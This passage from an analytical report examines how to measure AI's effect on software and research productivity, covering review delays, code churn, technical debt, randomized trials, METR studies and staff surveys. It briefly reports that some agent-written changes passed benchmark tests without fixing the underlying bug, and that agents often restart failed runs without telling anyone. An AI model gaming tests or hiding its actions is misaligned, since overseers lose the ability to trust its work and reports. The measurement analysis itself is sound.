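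Other companies have struggled more to get agents' code merged. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports on 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations that use LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Agents' requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. In the best organisations, 79% of agents' requests merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' requests did. At He and colleagues' company, requests labelled as AI-written merged as often as the rest, but people had directed most of the AI-written ones.

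### More than 700 firms

In October 2026, newspapers reported a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software firms. It reaches much the same conclusion as Demirer and colleagues' paper, but Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) confirms that they are separate studies. Chen and Stratton's data comes from Jellyfish, which analyses engineering teams' records, and covers 300 million work events and more than 700,000 employees between 2021 and March 2026.

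They also used a difference-in-differences design, but with whole firms. They identified when each firm began using AI agents and compared its change in output with that of firms that adopted at other times. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are far smaller than those on GitHub, partly because a firm's total includes employees who hardly use the tools.

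The study then looked at tickets in systems such as Jira, where teams record each task and group related tasks into larger features. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the rate at which firms completed tickets and features did not change significantly after they adopted agents, and neither did the size and complexity of the tickets. A modest gain could still fail to reach statistical significance, and the newspaper reports don't give the confidence interval. But if completed features had increased as much as code, a study of this size would probably have detected it.

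Review again accounts for much of the difference. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and the share of requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. Firms responded by having 14% more of their staff review code. Comments per request rose by 35%, but UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that AI wrote about 23% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% includes these, people wrote only about 4% more comments per request, while the number of requests rose by 23%.

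The study's comparison also weakened over time. By the end, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, so few were left to show what would have happened without them.

### Whether the gains are only late

The best reply to these studies is that they stopped too early. He and colleagues found that the gain in pull requests grew from about 1.5 times at three months after adoption to 2.0 times at nine months. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for only about seven months after adoption. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies spent heavily on computers for years before their productivity improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. Chen and Stratton note that many firms are still deciding how to use agents.

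A lag between pull requests and releases should leave evidence. In Demirer and colleagues' figures, pull requests rose to 2.5 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times. If each release now contains about 1.9 times as many changes, the release count understates what users are getting. If finished changes are waiting for a release, users may still get the gain later. If the extra requests are not being merged, or belong to projects that nobody releases, users may never get it. A company could find out which is happening by tracking the number of changes in each release and how long merged changes have been waiting to reach users.

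The reply is less convincing for code review. Waits get longer as review requests increase, so the delay will grow as AI writes more code unless reviewing also takes less effort. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to ease if AI's code improves enough to need less checking, but they found no sign of this up to March 2026.

A second reply is that some of the gain goes into work that never becomes a release. Commenting on an earlier, 500-firm version of Chen and Stratton's study, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may be spending the saved time on testing, more thorough reviews or repairs to old code, and that firms are keeping AI to low-risk jobs such as clearing bug backlogs. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring returns on AI, so it has some incentive to believe that the returns exist. But the point is sound, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leaves out software that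 companies build for their own use.

This matters even more for AI developers. Most research code never reaches a customer, because its purpose is to produce a result that informs a decision. If Anthropic's researchers ran three times as many useful experiments, the number of product releases might not change. So a release count can't show how much faster research is going, and a research team needs its own version of the DORA measures.

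### Measures for research

In machine learning research, the counterpart of lead time is the time from idea to trusted result. It starts when a researcher writes the question in an experiment log and ends when the result passes a check the team set in advance. For example, the check might require that a second person has read the analysis and that a repeat run with a different random seed agrees. The log must link each question to its runs and final write-up, and should separately record how long the work waited for people and for processors, since compute limits research too.

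Counting only finished work can make a team look faster than it is. Suppose a team logs 20 ideas. Eight produce trusted results in 10 days, four take 40 days, and eight are still open after 60. The median for finished ideas is 10 days, but the median for all 20 is 40, because the eight open ideas will take more than 60 days if they finish at all. If AI encourages researchers to start more ideas that they never finish, the median for finished ideas can stay at 10 days while much of the team's effort is wasted. The team should publish the share of ideas it abandons alongside the median.

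The share of runs that must be repeated corresponds to DORA's rework rate. Only repeats caused by a crash, a bug or a wrong setting should count. Researchers often repeat runs on purpose, to check a result or try another setting, so whoever starts a repeat has to record the reason. Agents often restart failed runs without telling anyone, so the system that launches runs should record these restarts automatically.

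A team should calculate this share by compute as well as by number of runs. Suppose it launches 90 small runs that use one processor-hour each and ten large ones that use 100 each, and has to repeat nine small runs and two large ones. It has repeated 11% of its runs, but those runs used 19% of its compute. AI could raise or lower this share, because agents can catch mistakes before a run starts but also make it easy to start a run without much thought.

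The counterpart of the change failure rate is the share of results later withdrawn. The team needs to list the results it has relied on and follow each one for the same period, such as six months. Otherwise, recent results will look better only because there has been less time to find their faults. Withdrawals should include any case where the team stops relying on a result because it was wrong, not just formal retractions of published papers.

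A low withdrawal rate can also mean that nobody checked. Suppose a team relies on 200 results, re-examines 40 of them and withdraws eight. Its withdrawal rate is 4%, but a fifth of the results it checked were wrong. The true share is probably in between, because people tend to recheck results that already look suspicious. Checking a random sample would give a fairer estimate, though a rough one. If five results out of a sample of 50 fail, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. Repeating large training runs would be expensive, so most audits would have to reanalyse saved outputs, which would not catch a fault in the training.

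These measures have to appear together. If researchers have more results to check and no more time, they may start accepting them after a glance, as the reviewers did at He and colleagues' company. The time to a trusted result would then fall because the team had lowered its standards, and only the random audit would reveal the change.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and calculated how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request. The rate stayed near 80% for requests with no trace of AI and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with one. The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024,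 before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. The rate doesn't measure how well people understand the code, and private codebases may differ, but a developer could calculate it for its own research code from existing records.

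## Correcting for churn, rework and technical debt

A change that lasts for years and one replaced ten days later count equally in totals of merged or released changes. If AI raises the share of work that has to be redone, a speedup calculated from those totals is too high. A company can estimate some of this rework from its version history, which shows when each line was added, changed and deleted.

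### Churn, rework and reverts

Churn is code that a team rewrites or deletes soon after merging it. To measure it, an analyst checks what share of the lines merged on a given day have been changed or deleted after a fixed period. If a team merged 1,000 lines on 1 March and 60 of them had been changed or deleted by 15 March, its two-week churn is 6%.

GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code changes, counts a line as churn if it is revised within two weeks of being written. Other vendors use three weeks or 30 days. GitClear's *Coding on Copilot* covers about 154 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. Of the lines that people revised in 2023, 71% were less than two weeks old and another 9% were less than a month old, so a one-month window would have counted only about an eighth more lines as churn. The 71% is a share of revised lines, not the churn rate, which was 5.5% of all changed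 lines that year.

Rework is a looser term for redoing work that people had considered finished. DORA counts unplanned deployments, project managers count reopened tickets, and several vendors count changes to code less than three weeks old, which is the same as churn.

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Version control software puts the word "Revert" in the commit message by default, so the revert rate (reverts divided by merged changes) is easy to calculate. But the rate misses every fault that an engineer repairs with a new change. Agents make such repairs easier, so a company's revert rate could fall without its code improving. This may partly explain why the rate fell slightly among the 802 developers in He and colleagues' study.

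Churn misses faults nobody notices within the window and everything an agent rewrote before the merge. It also includes harmless edits, such as giving a function a clearer name. Some early rewriting is useful. A team that doesn't know what its users want may do best to release a rough version, watch how people use it, and replace most of it a week later.

### Technical debt

Some of the harm from hasty code never appears as early rewriting. The programmer Ward Cunningham described this harm in a 1992 conference paper about a program for managing investments. He compared shipping first-version code to going into debt. The debt speeds up development as long as the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise the team pays interest, because every later change takes longer when people have to work around the imperfect code.

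In the technical debt metaphor, rewriting code early repays the debt. A team that never revises its code has no churn but accumulates debt, so low churn can be a bad sign.

Cunningham later explained that by "debt" he meant code written with an incomplete understanding of the problem, not careless code. A programmer usually learns about a problem by writing the first version, then uses what she learned in the rewrite. If an agent wrote the first version and she only skimmed it, the code still has technical debt, but she lacks the understanding she needs to rewrite it.

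Analysts can estimate technical debt by adding up the time needed for repairs. Sonar's tools assign a repair time to each problem they find. The debt ratio is the total repair time divided by the estimated time to write the code, which is 30 minutes per line by default. A program of 10,000 lines with 300 hours of repairs has a ratio of 6%. If AI writes the same program in 20,000 lines with 400 hours of repairs, the ratio falls to 4%, although the repairs would take longer. Repair hours are therefore a better measure than the ratio when AI makes code longer.

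Version history offers other clues, such as how much code is duplicated and how often people clean up old code. None of these reveals debt in the design itself, for example when two services each keep their own copy of customers' addresses and the copies disagree.

The interest on technical debt is harder to measure because it depends on what people try to do later. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* describes an experiment designed to measure it, using pairs of linked tasks. The second task is the same in each case, but it starts from code that either an agent or a person wrote for the first task. The researchers found a consistent disadvantage for the agents' code.

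Interest can also take months to outweigh the original gain. In *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, the software consultant James Shore models a project in which maintenance leaves less and less time for new features. After three years the team adopts AI, which doubles both its output and its maintenance burden. New work jumps, but the gain disappears within five months, and the team then does less new work than it would have without AI. These results come from Shore's assumptions about maintenance, not from measurements. But if he is even roughly right, a company that measured its speedup in the first few months would report a gain and miss the later loss.

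### What the measurement companies found

Most of the large datasets on churn belong to companies that sell measurement tools, and alarming findings help to sell them.

Churn in GitClear's data rose from 3.3% of changed lines in 2020 to 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023, the year AI coding assistants became popular. The number of code repositories in the data grew from 497 to 1,294 over the same period, so some of the rise may come from new customers with different habits. GitClear's warning that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024 was a projection by an OpenAI model, which fitted a curve to the earlier years. According to *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026), churn in GitClear's data did roughly double from 2020 to 2024.

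GitClear's newest analysis covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplicated code rose 81% and that work on code untouched for more than a year fell 74%. Churn rose "only somewhat", according to GitClear's chief executive, William Harding. *AI-Assisted Coding* (flamehaven, 2026) points out that the data don't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes over those years, such as a different mix of repositories or developers.

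*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) comes closer to isolating AI's effect because it uses records of how much each developer used AI. It covers 2,172 developer-weeks at commercial teams between September and December 2025. Developers churned an average of 9 lines in weeks when they didn't use AI, while regular users churned 87, or 9.4 times as many by GitClear's unrounded figures. Regular users' output on a composite measure was 4.2 times as high.

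The ninefold gap in churn is less serious than it sounds, partly because non-users had little churn. Non-users made 4.3 commits a week and regular users made 22.5, so churn per commit was about two lines for non-users and about four for regular users.

Harding lists three other differences between the two groups. Heavy users are more often senior engineers, they more often work at start-ups, and they use AI most in weeks when they are building something new with few interruptions. New products involve a lot of rewriting with or without AI. When Harding compared regular users with themselves in the same week a year earlier, their output had risen by about 25%, far less than the 4.2-fold gap between the groups. If differences between people and projects explain most of the gap in output, they probably explain much of the gap in churn too.

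The largest figure for churn comes from *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) by Faros, another company that analyses engineering records. It uses two years of data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Churn was 861% higher in the quarters of highest use.

Faros defines churn as lines deleted divided by lines added in a quarter, whatever the age of the deleted lines. If a team adds 10,000 lines and deletes 400 of them within two weeks, its ratio is 0.04. If it also removes an old module of 6,000 lines, the ratio rises to 0.64, though the team has rewritten no more of its new code. Faros acknowledges that its data can't distinguish between hasty code that people soon replaced, old systems that AI finally made practical to replace, and faster polishing of code that engineers were never happy with.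 GitClear's finding that work on old code has fallen sharply counts against the second explanation, at least if the two companies' customers are similar.

The percentage may also overstate how much a typical team changed. In GitClear's data, people deleted about one line for every two they added in both 2020 and 2023. If Faros' teams had started at that ratio, a 9.6-fold rise would mean deleting almost five lines for each one they added, and their codebases would be shrinking fast. They must have started much lower, and percentage changes from a low base can be very large. For example, if nine teams stay the same and a tenth goes from deleting 1 line per 100 added to deleting 87, the average change across the ten teams is +860%. Faros excluded outliers, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

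Its incident figures have a similar problem. Monthly incidents rose 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2%. With a constant number of developers, incidents per pull request would have risen about 36%, but Faros reports a rise of 242.7%. The averages may come from different sets of teams, or a few teams that started with very few incidents may dominate them. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), which uses the latest twelve months of data, reports a 14.5% rise in incidents per pull request. Teams may have learned to use the tools more safely, but bugs per pull request rose 43.9% in the newer data, compared with 28.7% in the earlier data.

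Waydev, which also sells tools to engineering managers, puts the initial acceptance rate of AI-written code at 80 to 90%, falling to 10 to 30% after later revisions. Taken literally, these figures mean that people later revise about 63% to 89% of the AI-written code they accept. That is more than ten times the churn rate GitClear found in 2023, so the two companies are almost certainly measuring different things. The gap could be explained by Waydev treating a whole accepted block as revised once somebody edits one line of it. Waydev's figure can't be interpreted without knowing how it defines a revision.

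Independent academics have found smaller effects in the short run. He and colleagues saw no rise in quick follow-up fixes at their company. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, matched open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. Adopters' output rose sharply and then fell back, but their code showed lasting increases in complexity and in warnings from automated checkers. These increases are closer to Cunningham's debt than to churn, and the study's comparison group makes it stronger evidence than the vendors' before-and-after figures.

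### Changes that pass the tests but would not merge

Churn depends on somebody noticing a fault after the merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined which changes experienced people would have stopped before the merge. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. A model writes a change to fix each bug, and the project's automated tests determine whether the change passes.

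METR asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes and used those reviews to adjust the result. For example, if they accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI ones, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%.

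Many of the rejections were for more than untidy style. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that some changes passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. The tests can also be too strict. When OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

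METR doesn't regard the result as a hard limit on what the agents could do, because they had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments as a human developer would. The agents are also much weaker than those of late 2026. The finding is most useful as a warning that output counts depend on how carefully a company reviews code. A company with careful reviewers would have merged only about half of these changes until someone fixed the rest, so a company that skipped review would have reported twice the output.

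### Anthropic's account of Claude's code

Anthropic describes good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. It uses records of coding sessions to assess whether Claude's code works. Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. By May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the least clearly specified work, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. Another Claude model judges the sessions, counting one as a success only if the user didn't have to make corrections. As with the automation index, some of the rise could come from people checking less closely.

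Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge whether other engineers can build on Claude's code. Many employees believe that this code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though Anthropic acknowledges that staff don't fully agree. The company expects Claude's code to be better than human code within the year. The summary beneath that passage leaves out both the disagreement and the words "many believe", so quoting it makes the evidence sound firmer than it is.

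If the staff are right, adjusting for quality changes the timing of Anthropic's speedup. Code per contributor rose 3.2-fold between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If a line was worth 0.8 of a human-written line in late 2025 and a full human-written line in mid-2026, the value of the code per contributor rose fourfold, so the gain by late 2025 was smaller than the gain in lines and the later growth was faster.

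Engineers who now read a smaller share of the code cannot judge its average quality well. Anthropic could test their opinion by having Claude rebuild features that people built in 2024, from the same starting point. Engineers or agents would then make the same follow-up change to both versions, and the company could compare how long the change took and how many faults it introduced in each.

### A quality-adjusted ratio

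A simple correction subtracts the rewritten work, along with any further cost it caused. Let $N$ be the units of work a team produced in a period, $R$ the number of those it had to rewrite, and $k$ the further cost of each rewritten unit, measured in units of work. Quality-adjusted output is

$$Q = N - (1 + k)\,R$$

Suppose a team produced 100 units before AI and rewrote 5 of them. With AI it produces 200 in the same working time and rewrites 40. If each rewritten unit reduces output by 1.5 units, the unit itself plus a further half unit, adjusted output is $100 - 1.5 \times 5 = 92.5$ before AI and $200 - 1.5 \times 40 = 140$ with AI. The raw ratio is 2.0 and the adjusted ratio is about 1.51.

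The formula subtracts each rewritten unit in full because the total of 200 usually includes both the original and its replacement. If the team counted only one of them, the rewritten unit should stay in the total and only $k$ should be subtracted.

| Further cost $k$ | Ratio if the total includes both versions | Ratio if it includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
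| 2 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

The value of $k$ is a matter of judgement, and it is easy to count the same effort twice. If the team did the rewriting within the measured period, the hours spent on it have already reduced the number of units the team could produce. $k$ should include only effort that the count doesn't already reflect, such as another team's time handling an outage, or repairs in the following quarter.

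The value of $k$ may also differ between the two periods. An agent might make repairs easier, so that $k$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the ratio is 1.69. Or nobody on the team might understand the faulty code, so that $k$ rises to 1 and the ratio falls to 1.30. The analyst also has to decide how much of the rewriting was useful exploration. If half of it was in both periods, and $k$ is 0.5 throughout, the ratio is 1.77.

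At the churn rates GitClear measured up to 2023, the correction for churn would be small. With $k$ at 0.5, a rise in churn from 3.6% to 5.5% lowers a speedup estimate by about 3%. A doubling to 7.2% lowers it by about 6%, far less than the uncertainty over verbosity. The correction becomes large only when churn reaches something like the 20% in the example. Debt that appears after the window closes could have a much larger effect, and the formula leaves it out unless $k$ includes a guess at it.

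A company should therefore publish $N$, $R$ and its time window next to the adjusted ratio, so that readers can choose their own $k$.

### Throwaway scripts, wrong results and machine learning systems

Churn means little for experiment code. If a researcher writes a script to test one idea, reads the result and deletes the script a week later, two-week churn counts every line, even though the researcher did nothing wrong. An AI developer could calculate churn only for shared code, such as its training library and evaluation tools. Scripts often become shared without anyone deciding that they should, so the best rule is to start counting when a second person or project begins to use the code.

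Agents also copy code from one experiment to the next. The duplication is harmless until a copied function turns out to have a bug, because an engineer who fixes the original may leave the bug in thirty other copies.

Errors in results matter far more, and churn doesn't detect them. If a bug in the scoring code makes a training method look better than it is, nobody has a reason to touch that code, so its churn stays at zero while colleagues build further experiments on the result. The same formula applies, with $k$ as the work each wrong result wastes before somebody finds the mistake. Suppose a team ran 100 experiments before AI, two of them wrong, and runs 200 with AI, ten of them wrong. The unadjusted ratio is 2. The adjusted ratio is 1.59 if each wrong result wastes five further experiments' worth of work, and 1.15 if it wastes ten. In the second case, an error rate of 5%, which would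 look unremarkable in a table of churn figures, removes most of the gain.

Machine learning systems also build up debt that no tool can find by examining the code. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described it in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). The part that learns is usually a small fraction of the system, and they wrote that a mature system might be 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Models also mix their inputs, so a change to one input can change how the model uses all the others. Other teams may depend on a model's output without telling its owners, so improving the model can break those teams' systems. Old experimental branches left in the code make every later change harder to test.

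Agents are good at writing glue code and starting new branches, so these are the kinds of debt AI is most likely to add quickly. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that a team that is still moving fast may have a lot of debt, because the full effects of debt appear only over time. They suggested asking how easily the team can test an entirely new method at full scale, how precisely it can measure the effect of a change, and how quickly new members become useful.

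A developer could track technical debt by timing engineering tasks every quarter, but better AI tools would speed up the tasks and hide the growing debt. To measure the debt separately, the developer could give one fixed version of an agent the same task, such as adding a new data source to the training pipeline, on saved copies of the codebase from different dates. If the agent needs twice as many attempts on the 2026 copy as on the 2024 copy, the codebase has become harder to work with, even if staff are finishing tasks faster.

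## Comparing with work done without AI

The earlier steps mostly improve the measurement of output with AI, which is one half of the speedup ratio. The other half is the counterfactual, or what the same people would have produced without AI. A company can estimate it by asking people, comparing periods or groups, or choosing at random who uses AI or which tasks they use it for.

Asking people takes little effort and can be done anywhere, but it relies on them knowing how long their work would have taken without AI and all understanding the question the same way. An engineer who hasn't written code herself for five months can only guess how long it would have taken.

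Comparing a team with its own past assumes that nothing else important changed. Suppose developers who adopt AI go from 20 merged changes a month to 30, while colleagues who don't adopt it go from 20 to 24. The adopters now merge 1.5 times as many changes as before, but only 1.25 times as many as their colleagues. The second figure is accurate only if, without AI, the adopters would have improved as much as their colleagues did. It is too high if the most ambitious engineers adopt first, or if the colleagues produce less because they spend time reviewing the adopters' code.

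Random assignment removes most of these problems because AI use no longer depends on how ambitious the person is or how easy the task is. Researchers still have to assume that people stick to their assignment, that working with AI on one task doesn't affect the next, and that the people and tasks in the trial resemble those outside it.

### Differences between programmers

Even a randomised trial can mislead if it is small, because programmers differ so much from one another. Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant found this by accident in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), while testing whether people programmed faster at a terminal connected to the computer (online) or by handing in programs and waiting for the results (offline). Twelve experienced programmers each solved one problem online and another offline.

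Debugging the algebra problem took about 35 hours on average online and 50 offline. But individual times ranged from 6 to 170 hours, and people still remember the study mainly for this 28-to-1 ratio.

Thomas Dickey pointed out in 1981 that the 28:1 ratio compared people working under different conditions, some in machine-level code and others in a high-level language. Lutz Prechelt added in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999) that comparing the slowest person with the fastest exaggerates the typical difference. In a larger collection of experiments, he found that the slowest quarter of programmers usually took roughly two to four times as long as the fastest quarter.

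This smaller difference is still large enough to make a small trial unreliable. Suppose the slowest quarter of programmers take about three times as long as the fastest quarter, and a company gives an AI tool to eight of its sixteen programmers, chosen at random. Even if the tool does nothing, there is about a one-in-three chance that one group will take at least 28% longer than the other. The company would need about 120 programmers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a speedup of 1.2 times. Alternatively, each programmer can work both with and without the tool, so that differences in speed between programmers cancel out.

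### The first trials of AI coding tools

Sida Peng and three colleagues ran the best-known early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it.

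The 55.8% reduction in time means that people worked 2.26 times as fast, a 126% increase in productivity. People often misquote this result. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), for example, gives it as a 55.8% increase in productivity. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89% less time, or from 1.27 to about 9 times as fast. Such a wide interval is to be expected with so few people, given how much programmers differ. The task was also short, self-contained and of a kind that is common in the public code such models learn from.

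Zheyuan Cui, Peng and colleagues tested Copilot during ordinary work in field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. Each firm randomly chose which developers got access first. Those who took up the tool completed about 26% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of about 10 points, so even with thousands of developers the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. An earlier analysis, also cited in *Engineering Signals*, found increases of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

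*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the 26% gain was concentrated among junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. He and colleagues cite more recent work in which experienced developers gained the most. Using agents well may take different skills from using autocomplete, since directing an agent requires knowing what the finished code should look like.

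Google's trial, published in 2024, gave 96 of its engineers the same task, modelled on the company's own work. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, again with a wide confidence interval. Google's result and Peng's are the two ends of the 21–56% range that He and colleagues give for randomised trials of this period. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of newer tools, notes that results from field experiments differ, with some showing no significant change in merged pull requests.

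### METR's 2025 trial

METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025, used the second way of dealing with differences between people. The 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI, before METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Because every developer worked under both conditions, a slow developer raised the average time in both. The estimates also let METR adjust for differences in task size.

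The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR (2026) reports that tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not speed up these developers, but weak evidence about how much it slowed them down.

The result applies to people who knew their code very well and worked on large, mature projects with the models of early 2025. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up may matter more now than the slowdown, because companies still ask staff for the same kind of estimate. But people don't always overestimate the gain. The programmers in Peng's trial guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain.

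It is therefore risky to correct a survey with the error from METR's trial, because the error can be applied in two ways that give different results, and the trial gives no reason to prefer either. The developers thought their tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, when they actually took 119% as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing a reported fourfold gain by 1.5 leaves a gain of 2.7. METR more often describes the error as a gap of about 40 percentage points of time. A fourfold gain means taking 25% of the time needed without AI, and adding 39 points makes that 64%, a gain of 1.6.

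### Developers who will not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero effect. The table gives each trial's result as a multiple of the speed or output without AI.

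| Trial | Measured change with AI | Multiple | 95% interval for the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 55.8% less time | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more pull requests | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Google | 21% less time | 1.27 | wide |
| METR, early 2025 | 19% more time | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18% less time | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
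| METR, late 2025, new developers | 4% less time | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

METR calls its newer results unreliable and thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than those results show. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

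Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and cuts the other three to an hour each. All ten take 34.5 hours with AI instead of 50, so her real speedup is 1.45. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a speedup of only 1.11.

The earlier trial had some of this bias too. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to package as a task, although AI might have helped more there.

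Other problems arose after METR assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the trial underestimates the time needed without AI and therefore the speedup. Other developers found it hard to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent ran. When METR studied its own staff's coding sessions, the person with the largest apparent time savings ran more than two agents at once on average. A trial that assigns one task at a time can't measure gains from working this way.

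O'Reilly takes METR's experience to mean that controlled measurement is now nearly impossible. METR is less pessimistic and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Fixed tasks may not resemble real work, and the people who expect the most from AI would be the most likely to refuse to work without it for weeks. All of these designs also get more expensive as AI improves, because they require paying people to do the slower work without it.

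An AI developer can avoid making anyone work without AI by measuring each new model against the previous one. When a model is ready for internal use, the company could give it to a random half of its teams for three weeks while the rest keep the old one. It could then multiply the gains from successive models to estimate the total, as statisticians do when they link yearly price indices. The errors accumulate, so if each comparison has a standard error of 10%, the product of five has a standard error of about 22%. Three weeks may also be too short for people to learn what a new model can do, so the company would have to follow some teams for longer.

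### Asking technical workers

Because trials have become so difficult, METR's most recent broad estimate comes from its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. METR asked about the value of respondents' work in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of them working without AI their team would need to hire as replacements, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

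METR expected the first and third questions to get matching answers, since taking twice as long is much the same as producing half as much, but the answers differed noticeably. Respondents were probably estimating something real, but imprecisely.

Survey respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the gain that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting in the same months, when AI was slowing them down. The survey respondents were different people doing more varied work, so their estimate may have been right. But if they misjudged AI's effect in the same way, the growth from 1.3 to 2 is better evidence than either number.

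METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third person's agents did seem to be producing an impressive amount, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them better calibrated or too sceptical.

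Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. Surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, but METR notes that most of the relevant experiments were done in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later. Better tools therefore explain some of the difference.

To improve such surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. It also suggests attaching real money to the answers. Its respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but they didn't have to pay. A company could ask staff what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, then take it away from a few at random and pay them.

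### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic has asked its staff about productivity several times, but the question has changed, which makes the answers hard to compare. The 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* asked "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" and offered bands such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". The 132 engineers who answered reported a gain of about 50%. Getting more done can include work that people would otherwise have skipped, so this question measures how much they produced but not how valuable it was.

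Anthropic surveyed 16 people for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. According to *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter that quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the respondents' estimates of their extra productivity ranged from 30% to 700% (1.3 to 8 times as productive), with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Without the highest estimate, the mean would fall to about 115%.

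A survey of fewer than 20 people had also given a median estimate of 2 times for the previous model, Opus 4.5, but a mean above 3. The mean was probably lower for the newer model because a few different people answered, not because Anthropic's staff became less productive when they received a better model.

In its much larger poll of March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff over Slack how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models. Anthropic says the question covered output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median answer was around four times as much.

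The restriction to projects people would have worked on anyway helps because it excludes personal apps and other side projects, but it doesn't exclude extra work within a project, such as a fifth set of plots. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would make their estimates too high.

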